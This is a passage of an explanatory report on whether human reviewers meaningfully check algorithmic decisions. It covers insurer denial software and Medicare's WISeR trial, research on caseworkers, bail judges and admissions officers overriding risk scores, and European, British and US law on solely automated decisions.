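The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that many accounts of the case repeat. They base it on their claim that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal. They plead this only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they expect to prove later. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

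Even if the figure is right, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it is not the error rate for all denials. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would be 200 appeals out of 100,000 denials. If 180 of them succeed, the appeals have shown that 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has examined the other 99,800, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980.

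The 0.2% figure is also doubtful, because it comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Medicare Advantage patients appeal more often. A congressional committee told Cigna that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) links to 2024 figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, which the table also includes.

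| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, as the Lokken plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | Over 90% | About 0.2% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, prior authorisation | About 20% | About 80% | About 16% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | About 10% | About 80% | About 8% |

The last column is a rough minimum for the share of wrong denials. It is already high in the Cigna row, where about one denial in six was overturned. But the 80% success rate of appeals cannot be applied to denials that nobody appealed, because people who appeal are not typical of those who don't, as with the reviews of Australian home care levels. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, Christine Huberty, a lawyer for patients in Wisconsin, says that the clinicians treating her clients always disagree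 with the denial, as one would expect in cases that reach a lawyer. Narrowing the range would require independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody contested.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, since the patient may have sent in new records. Nor does it show that the software's forecast was bad, because 17 days can be a good estimate for a group of patients even when it is plainly wrong to stop paying for one of them on day 17.

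Winning an appeal may not help a patient for long. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately after a successful appeal so the company could begin another review. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband's care after brain surgery, then lost a third a few days later. He came home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. Her two wins would still count as successes in the reversal figures. NaviHealth said it may issue another denial because an obstacle to the patient going home no longer exists, or because it disagrees with the reviewer.

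### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare used little prior authorisation, which is one reason people chose it over Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026 the federal government began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It could affect about 6.4 million people and will run through 2031. A private company in each state uses AI to screen requests for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, some knee procedures and skin substitutes.

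Terzo reports that these companies can earn up to 20% of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for. A company could therefore receive up to $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure, but no share of savings for approving it. When the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced the trial in 2025, it promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse. But those clinicians work for companies that earn more by refusing more care. Any effect on the clinicians' decisions would depend on what their employer measures and rewards, as it did at naviHealth.

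In January 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked CMS for records of the trial, and it sued in March after receiving none. The roughly 1,000 pages that CMS then released show that two of the companies refused 5,944 requests in three months, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. The number of refusals is hard to interpret without the number of approvals, especially since the trial was meant to reduce waste. The 83-day wait is easier to judge because a patient in pain gets no injection during that time, even though no clinician has refused it.

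Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, lives two and a half hours from the clinic where he has had a spinal injection every quarter for several years. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, he arrived in February and learned that he needed approval first, so he had to return about a month later. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, but he has not gone.

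### Whether the rules reach targets and time

American law required case-by-case decisions before insurers had such software. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge held that a nursing home patient was entitled to an individual assessment of his need for therapy, and that Medicare's contractors could not use unauthorised blanket rules to refuse therapy. Federal regulators applied the same idea to algorithms in 2023. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but cannot end care because of the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first.

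California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

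PxDx, as ProPublica described it, would break all of these rules, because nobody considered the patient. The rules are less effective against a length-of-stay target. A medical director at naviHealth could comply fully by reading the whole file and writing careful reasons for a refusal, even if the target had already influenced whether the coordinator asked for an extension. None of these provisions sets a minimum time per case or regulates what an employer may measure. Requiring a clinician to make every refusal also doesn't help someone whose request is still pending after 83 days.

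UnitedHealth has offered to show that its medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they deny. That safeguard is worthwhile, but it does not cover the coordinators, who had the length-of-stay targets. An inspector who read only the denial letters would find a doctor's name on every one, at both Cigna and UnitedHealth. The evidence that the decisions were not simply the doctors' own came from scorecards and performance goals, which insurers do not normally publish.

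The state laws also leave out many patients. Large employers often pay for their staff's care themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. The federal Department of Labor regulates those plans. Medicare Advantage falls under the federal law that defeated most of the claims in the Lokken case. A retired Californian whose Medicare Advantage insurer stops paying for her nursing home will probably have to rely on the federal rule rather than on SB 1120.

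## Child-protection staff, judges and volunteers who were free to overrule

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who answer the child abuse hotline see a computer's risk score for most of the families reported to them and are free to disagree with it. Unlike the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches, they know what the caller said and can open the family's records. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, a software fault made some scores wrong, and researchers could later check how staff had responded to them. The staff did well despite the fault. Other studies have followed judges, admissions officers and volunteers who had a similar freedom, but in one large study most of the judges did worse than the system they were overruling.

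### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county's tool searches welfare, criminal justice and health records, then estimates the chances that the county will take each child into care and that somebody will call about the child again. It converts these into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score. If any child's score for going into care is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", though a screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

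De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the software's live database searches sometimes returned zeros instead of the real figures, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the score the tool should have displayed and compared it with the one staff saw. Most differences were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the launch. The researchers left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because staff had no choice about those.

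Screeners did not simply follow the tool, which would have meant investigating families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever their correct score was. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited these families decided that more than half of the first group needed services, compared with 15% of the others. This second comparison is valuable because it doesn't rely on the tool's estimate of risk.

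Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Some of the mistakenly labelled families presumably did need investigating because of what the caller had said. But below the highest scores, staff treated families with inflated scores much like families with correct ones.

The study is better evidence that staff made sound decisions despite the fault than that they noticed when a score was wrong, because screeners who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. There is some evidence that staff did pay attention to the score. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they investigated these families about equally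 often whether the displayed score was right or far too low, which is hard to explain if the displayed score caused the increase. Staff also do not seem to have realised that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think they might have if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score.

The researchers suggest two reasons why staff did well. Screeners could still look up the correct records in the county's data system, and they had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. New screeners who see a score from their first day may not develop the same skill.

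### Scores that rarely changed a decision in Douglas County

The Allegheny researchers had to infer from records how staff reasoned. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. As part of a randomised trial, some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would have to leave home within two years. Those teams were told to look at the score only after discussing the report and reaching an initial view.

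The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take more seriously the possibility that somebody had caused the child's cuts. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly associated with whether the team chose to investigate.

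When a score matched their own judgement, the caseworkers accepted it and went on to the next family. They had to decide whether to investigate, and they found mid-range scores, such as 12, useless because these didn't support either choice. When a score differed from their judgement, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

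Many of their reasons were good. The tool used only historical records, so it could not take account of an injury described in the new report or a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Teams closed four reports partly because the family was already getting help from a social worker or counsellor. But some of the explanations were guesses, and at least one common guess was wrong. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They also never questioned a score that supported what they had already decided, though it could have had the same faults.

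Eiermann and his colleagues did not have the outcomes to judge whether the teams' decisions were right. A team that closed a report with a score of 20 was not necessarily wrong, since about 65% of children with that score stay at home for the next two years. The staff also knew that researchers were recording them, and they had only just started using the tool.

The two counties may have differed partly because their staff saw the score at different points. Allegheny's screeners saw it while they were still deciding, and needed a supervisor's permission to ignore the highest scores. Douglas County's teams saw it when they already had an opinion to defend. Forming a view first is a sensible protection against automation bias, but it also makes a correct warning easier to dismiss. If Douglas County's scores had been wrong in the way Allegheny's were, the teams would probably have avoided most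 of the resulting mistakes, because they used the scores so little.

### Judging bail decisions when some outcomes are missing

American bail judges decide whether a defendant can go free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 of them in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. A tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

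The law in this city allows a bail judge to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A researcher can therefore measure how good the judges' decisions are, which is much harder in child protection. But a serious obstacle is that when a judge detains someone the tool would have released, nobody ever finds out whether that person would have misbehaved. The court learns this only about people who are released, including those the tool would have detained. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools. A researcher cannot solve it by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that isn't in the data.

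Angelova and her co-authors dealt with this in three steps. They first held the release rate constant, because a strict judge will see fewer new arrests than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people. They compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. If a judge releases 80 people out of 100, the rule releases the 80 with the lowest scores.

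Next, they estimated how many of those 80 would have misbehaved if all of them had been released. The court assigned cases to whichever judge was on shift, which was close to random, so the judges saw similar mixtures of people. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the low-scoring group against the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the line there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released.

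Finally, they subtracted the tool's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's actual rate. For example, the tool recommended release for roughly 84% of defendants, and the line for that group gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. If a judge released 84% of her defendants and 16% of those misbehaved, she did 2.2 percentage points worse than the tool.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. About 69% of all the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year.

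The judges in the study released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. The estimated rate for all defendants, including those in jail, was only 14.7%, which implies that about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the people the judges detained may not really have been safer than those they released, but there is no sign that they were more dangerous.

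The method assumes that the extended line is accurate. This seems reasonable, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far. A more cautious version still found that at least 87% of the judges did worse than the tool. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new violent crimes. But the 90% figure describes each judge's decisions as a whole, so a judge in that group may have made many good overrides and a larger number of bad ones.

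Other research on bail is less one-sided. In an earlier study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their usual standards more consistently. But in the first randomised trial of a risk tool in court, with 1,891 cases, judges made about as many mistakes with the tool's advice as without it. A further analysis of that trial found that automatically following the tool's recommendations would have led to more mistakes than judges made alone, and to unnecessarily harsh decisions. Whether overrides help therefore depends partly on how good the tool is.

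### What the better judges did differently

The judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as the others did. Years of experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge beat it. Only a police background did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The researchers could divide the judges into two groups only roughly, because the data were too noisy to be sure about most individuals. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the differences were not just luck.

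The weaker and better judges treated the facts that went into the tool, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the tool left out. The report each judge saw also contained the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charge and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain someone who lived out of state or had no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by the officer as a threat, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

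Irrelevant events also influenced the weaker judges. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another very serious crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. But over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Among all the judges, release rates after such a case fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

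In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors, particularly race. The better judges were also less likely to require money and more likely to order supervision or drug treatment. A person who gets treatment may be less likely to be arrested again, so some of these judges' advantage may come from the supervision and treatment they ordered rather than from better predictions.

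Angelova and her colleagues suggest telling judges regularly about released defendants who went on to misbehave, so that they can learn which facts matter. They did not test this, and it might make judges stricter, because a judge would hear about every release that went wrong but never about a person she had detained for no good reason. Public pressure seems to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, the judges facing it became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

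### Overrides and race

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to it but also systematically departed from its recommendations. As a result, the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

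Some of these departures were probably disagreements about what a sentence is for. Judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, but many judges also see them as less to blame, and judges are allowed to consider both when sentencing. A researcher who counted only new crimes would call this leniency a mistake, though the judge may have known the risk and accepted it. Bail decisions are easier to assess because the judges in Angelova's city were allowed only one aim.

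The departures by race are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, which they read as a possible sign of bias. If the judges knew facts about these defendants that the data did not include, it is not obvious why those facts would so often count against Black defendants. However, forbidding overrides would not have guaranteed equal treatment. HDSI (2021), a data science initiative at Harvard, reports in its summary of a lecture by Stevenson that the risk score itself had racial disparities.

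Kentucky judges could already see defendants' risk scores when, in June 2011, they began to receive an explicit recommendation of lenient bail for defendants below a cut-off. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases on either side of the change and found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright also found that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, even though the recommendation was the same for both, because some judges followed it more than others.

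An earlier version of the Kentucky study, as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, traced the gap to two causes. Judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed it more closely. The second cause can create a gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose half of all low-scoring defendants get lenient bail before the change. The recommendation then raises the share to 90% in a county with 900 white and 100 Black low-scoring defendants, but only to 60% in a county with 500 of each. Across the two counties, 79% of white defendants would then get lenient bail, compared with 65% of Black defendants.

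Discretion has also reduced racial gaps. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of Allegheny's call screeners, which found that investigation rates for Black and white children differed by 9 points under the staff's decisions and would have differed by 20 points if the county had followed the algorithm alone. In the city Angelova studied, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool did, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. An agency therefore cannot tell whether overrides make its decisions more or less equal without checking the results by race.

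### Volunteers who made the predictions worse

In an experiment, researchers can control what a reviewer knows. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova asked 292 volunteers in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a maths test. The volunteers saw nine facts about each of 20 pupils, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some volunteers had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the others could adjust it first.

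People who could not adjust the model's predictions chose to use the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust them chose it 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 for people who could not make changes.

The volunteers changed 63% of the predictions, usually by a modest amount, but were slightly less likely to change those with large errors. They adjusted 60% of the predictions that were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the rest. They also made smaller changes to the worst predictions. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the volunteers failed as an "emergency brake".

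This is a fair description of the result, but the task made success very difficult. The volunteers had only the same nine facts as the model. A very large error probably meant that the pupil was unusual, such as one from a poor family with no college plans who happened to be brilliant at maths. Nothing in the profile would have shown this, so the prediction would have looked sensible. The volunteers also had no particular expertise and got no feedback between predictions. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to second-guess a model when they have no information beyond what the model has, but weaker evidence about a caseworker who has met the person.

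### How far reviewers defer to a score

The volunteers also showed a mild form of automation bias. When they adjusted a prediction, they changed it slightly less if it came from the model than if it came from a person, even though the two predictions were almost identical.

The best field evidence on whether a score sways experts comes from a selective American university. Lee, Alvero and their co-authors trained two equally defensible models on slightly different sets of past applications to predict which applicants the university would admit. For each of 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants. The researchers could therefore compare similar applicants whose higher or lower score was shown by chance, without knowingly using a worse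 model for anyone.

Displaying the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data rule out an effect much larger than one point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but ignored small differences. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also did not test whether the decisions were good, since there is no agreed list of the applicants who deserved a place.

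The university had given officers little reason to defer to the score. They saw it as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, no cut-off applied, and they could also read recommendation letters that the models had not used. Catalonia's prison service steers its staff much more strongly. Its RisCanvi system predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff then confirm or change the result. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which simulated this procedure in two experiments, reports that staff agree with the real system 96.8% of the time. The researchers think the design may encourage agreement, because staff don't have to enter their own judgement before seeing the system's. As in Poland, though, some of that agreement may be genuine.

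Judges seem to defer less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no good evidence that they rely too much on risk tools, and Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Kentucky is a partial exception, because an explicit recommendation changed decisions even though judges could already see the scores. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, who could point out that they had followed official advice if a defendant committed a crime after release. This is a kind of deference, but it comes from concern about blame and would not go away if judges checked the file more carefully.

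De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that these findings differ because the tasks differ. Most studies of automation bias involve tasks such as reading a scan or monitoring a cockpit, where the answer already exists and a careful person could find it. Studies in which people unreasonably ignore an algorithm mostly involve predicting what somebody will do. Bail, sentencing and child protection all require such predictions, so it is less surprising that reviewers in these fields often trust their own opinion too much. Time pressure and complicated tasks make people more likely to defer to the algorithm.

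### When overrides help

The studies differ in so many ways that no single condition can explain the results, but the information available to reviewers is clearly important.

| Reviewers | Facts they had that the tool lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call screeners | The call and the correct records | Investigated families with wrongly low scores about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores |
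| Douglas County caseworkers | The new report and local knowledge | Rarely changed a decision because of the score; accuracy unknown |
| Bail judges in Angelova's city | Address, details of the charge, an officer's concerns | 90% did worse than the tool and 10% did better |
| Swiss volunteers | None | Slightly less accurate than the unaltered predictions |
| Admissions officers | Recommendation letters and the university's priorities | No detectable effect of which score they saw; accuracy not tested |

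Extra information makes a good override possible, but the bail judges had plenty and most used it badly. Angelova and her co-authors cite similar results from other occupations. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees. Radiologists who saw an algorithm's predictions became no more accurate on average unless they also had background information about the patient.

The kind of mistake a reviewer is looking for probably matters as much. Allegheny's fault concerned the past, so if the software had recorded no previous contact with a family but the file showed several investigations, a screener could see the true history without predicting anything. A bail judge who thinks the tool has underestimated someone's risk has no such record to check and must forecast better than a tool based on thousands of earlier cases. This also limits how far the bail results apply to rule-bound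 decisions about benefits and care. An Arkansas nurse did not need to predict a crime to see that 32 hours of help were too few, nor did a Dutch prosecutor who knew that a traffic sign was missing.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues think it helped the Allegheny screeners to have worked without the tool, but years on the bench did not help the bail judges. This may be because experience improves judgement only when people find out whether they were right. A screener who has closed a report may hear about the same child again, and a colleague's visit will show whether an investigation was justified. Bail judges get much less feedback, and the Swiss volunteers got none. No study here has varied feedback alone, so this explanation is a guess.

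The bail study suggests that an agency would find it difficult to get the benefit of overrides without the harm by reserving the power for its best reviewers. The best judges had no more experience than the others and overrode about as often, and even with hundreds of cases for a typical judge, the researchers could not reliably measure each judge's performance.

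## How the law tells a real reviewer from a nominal one

Bail judges and child-protection staff clearly had the power to overrule their tools, whether or not they used it well. It is often less clear whether a recruiter or loan officer who approves what software proposes has that power in practice. This matters because European data protection law has special rules restricting solely automated decisions, which don't apply if someone was meaningfully involved. Colorado's recent rules instead presume that a score influenced the decision if the person deciding saw it, and the employer has to show otherwise.

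### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the examples of refusing an online credit application and rejecting a job applicant without human intervention.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. The Netherlands uses this third exception to let agencies automate decisions that don't involve profiling, which is the automated evaluation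 of someone's personal characteristics. Agencies could, for example, automate the decision on a child benefit application that depends only on a few recorded facts.

An organisation that does not qualify for an exception, or doesn't want the duties that come with one, can instead add a person to the process. If a clerk earns €20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each case, each review costs only about 17 cents. In their guidelines on Article 22, quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the European data protection authorities warn that an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". They add that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

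By this standard, a reviewer whom the law forbids to change the result is not meaningfully involved. If an EU country copied Australia's home care system, the funding level would probably count as a solely automated decision, even though an assessor spends hours with each applicant. But the country's parliament could authorise the system under the third exception, so Article 22 would not necessarily give the assessor any more power.

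### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

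SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. If that was right, nobody had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

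The ruling makes it harder to rely on a token human reviewer, because the court considered the score's effect on the applicant rather than whether a bank employee had signed the refusal. But it did not say how much reliance on the score is too much. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be simply following the score, or they may be reading each applicant's accounts and finding the same unpaid debts that lowered it. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, and the court did not explain what evidence would distinguish them.

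It also left the German court to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provided a valid exception, though it expressed serious doubts. The case concerned an outside agency, and a gap is less of a worry if one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. The same reasoning could well apply to a firm that sells job applicants' scores to employers.

### Uber's review of suspected fraud

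Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber ran both the software and the human review. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that a computer had in effect dismissed them. Uber answered that a specialist team examined those signs and made the decision, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

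The appeal court disagreed, holding in its rulings of 4 April 2023 that Uber had failed to show that the team's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and there was little sign that they had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about how the automated decisions had worked. In a parallel case, it took a similar view of the software that allocated rides and set fares.

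The missing conversations mattered because a driver may have an innocent explanation for an odd route, and a reviewer who never asks has only the data that led the software to flag the driver. Uber had to show that the review was real, and only Uber had the records to do so. The court therefore did not have to find that the team could never have disagreed with the software.

### The Dutch regulator's criteria

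The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its draft for comment in March 2025 and planned a revised version for later that year. The draft covers the reviewer's knowledge, the design of the software, the working process and how the organisation is run. The regulator stresses that the draft is not a checklist, because what makes a review meaningful depends on the decision.

Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the software does not take into account. In one of the regulator's examples, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dental appointment that day. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, and an algorithm produces a wrong result because of the missing data. If reviewers are not free to decide whether such facts matter, the decision may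 still count as solely automated.

Reviewers must also be able to use their formal authority in practice. The regulator describes a manager who sees immediately that the system has linked an alert about an underperforming employee to the wrong person, but who has never been told how to make changes in the system. Staff should also be able to disagree without fear of punishment, though the organisation can still check the quality of their work. The regulator cites an adviser in the Polish profiling pilot, who recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". This is more direct evidence of pressure than general reports that Polish staff were worried, although it is one person's recollection.

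The regulator says only that a review becomes less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, and that the right amount of time depends on the context. This is reasonable, since checking a date takes less time than judging whether someone is fit to work. But without a minimum, an inspector and an employer can easily disagree about whether a minute is enough. The regulator also warns about targets for the number of cases a reviewer must finish in a day, which American rules on review by clinicians mostly don't address.

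Another of its examples shows why disagreeing can be hard even with enough time. A recruiter interviews a candidate and concludes from experience that he would be a poor leader, but software has given him a score of 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. Because the recruiter is weighing an impression against a number, they may start to doubt a sound judgement. But the regulator acknowledges that the impression may be a prejudice, and the risk of prejudice is sometimes a good reason to use an algorithm.

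The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. That should help with automation bias, but training cannot make up for a reviewer's lack of authority. The regulator is perhaps too optimistic in saying that meaningful intervention can generally be organised well for rule-based algorithms because their steps are relatively simple. The Arkansas care formula was rule-based, yet senior officials testified that they could not explain it.

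### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording comes from the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers the police and other law enforcement bodies. Parallel provisions in the UK version of the GDPR cover employers, lenders and most public agencies.

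The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A minister can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could provide certainty, but they would also allow a minister to classify a very brief check as meaningful without giving the reviewer any more control.

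The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had already said in its AI guidance under the old law that reviewers had to weigh the system's recommendation and consider other factors, rather than apply the recommendation routinely. They also needed the authority and competence to go against it. Nothing in the new wording suggests that Parliament wanted a lower standard.

The larger change concerns decisions that fail the test. Under the old law, a significant decision could not be solely automated unless an exception applied. Now organisations can usually automate one if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still face stricter limits and generally need explicit consent or a basis in law.

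This removes one reason for having a token human, since a company can now openly automate many decisions it previously had to give to a person. But the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. A company can avoid them by claiming that its staff are meaningfully involved, so it still has some reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do.

The safeguard gives people a right to "human intervention", without the word "meaningful". But if a police force withholds the safeguards to protect an investigation, it must reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". A court would probably require something similar of ordinary interventions, because a reviewer who could not change a decision would be of no use to someone contesting it. Ministers could settle the point by using their power to add detail to the safeguards.

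### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. In most cases it applies when a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

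Whether the Act applies is a separate question from whether the reviewer has control. Suppose a manager interviews every candidate and uses a software score only to choose between the last two. She has control, because she could have chosen either of them on good grounds. The Act may still apply, because the score also affected the outcome.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and are closer to the European approach. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that they apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

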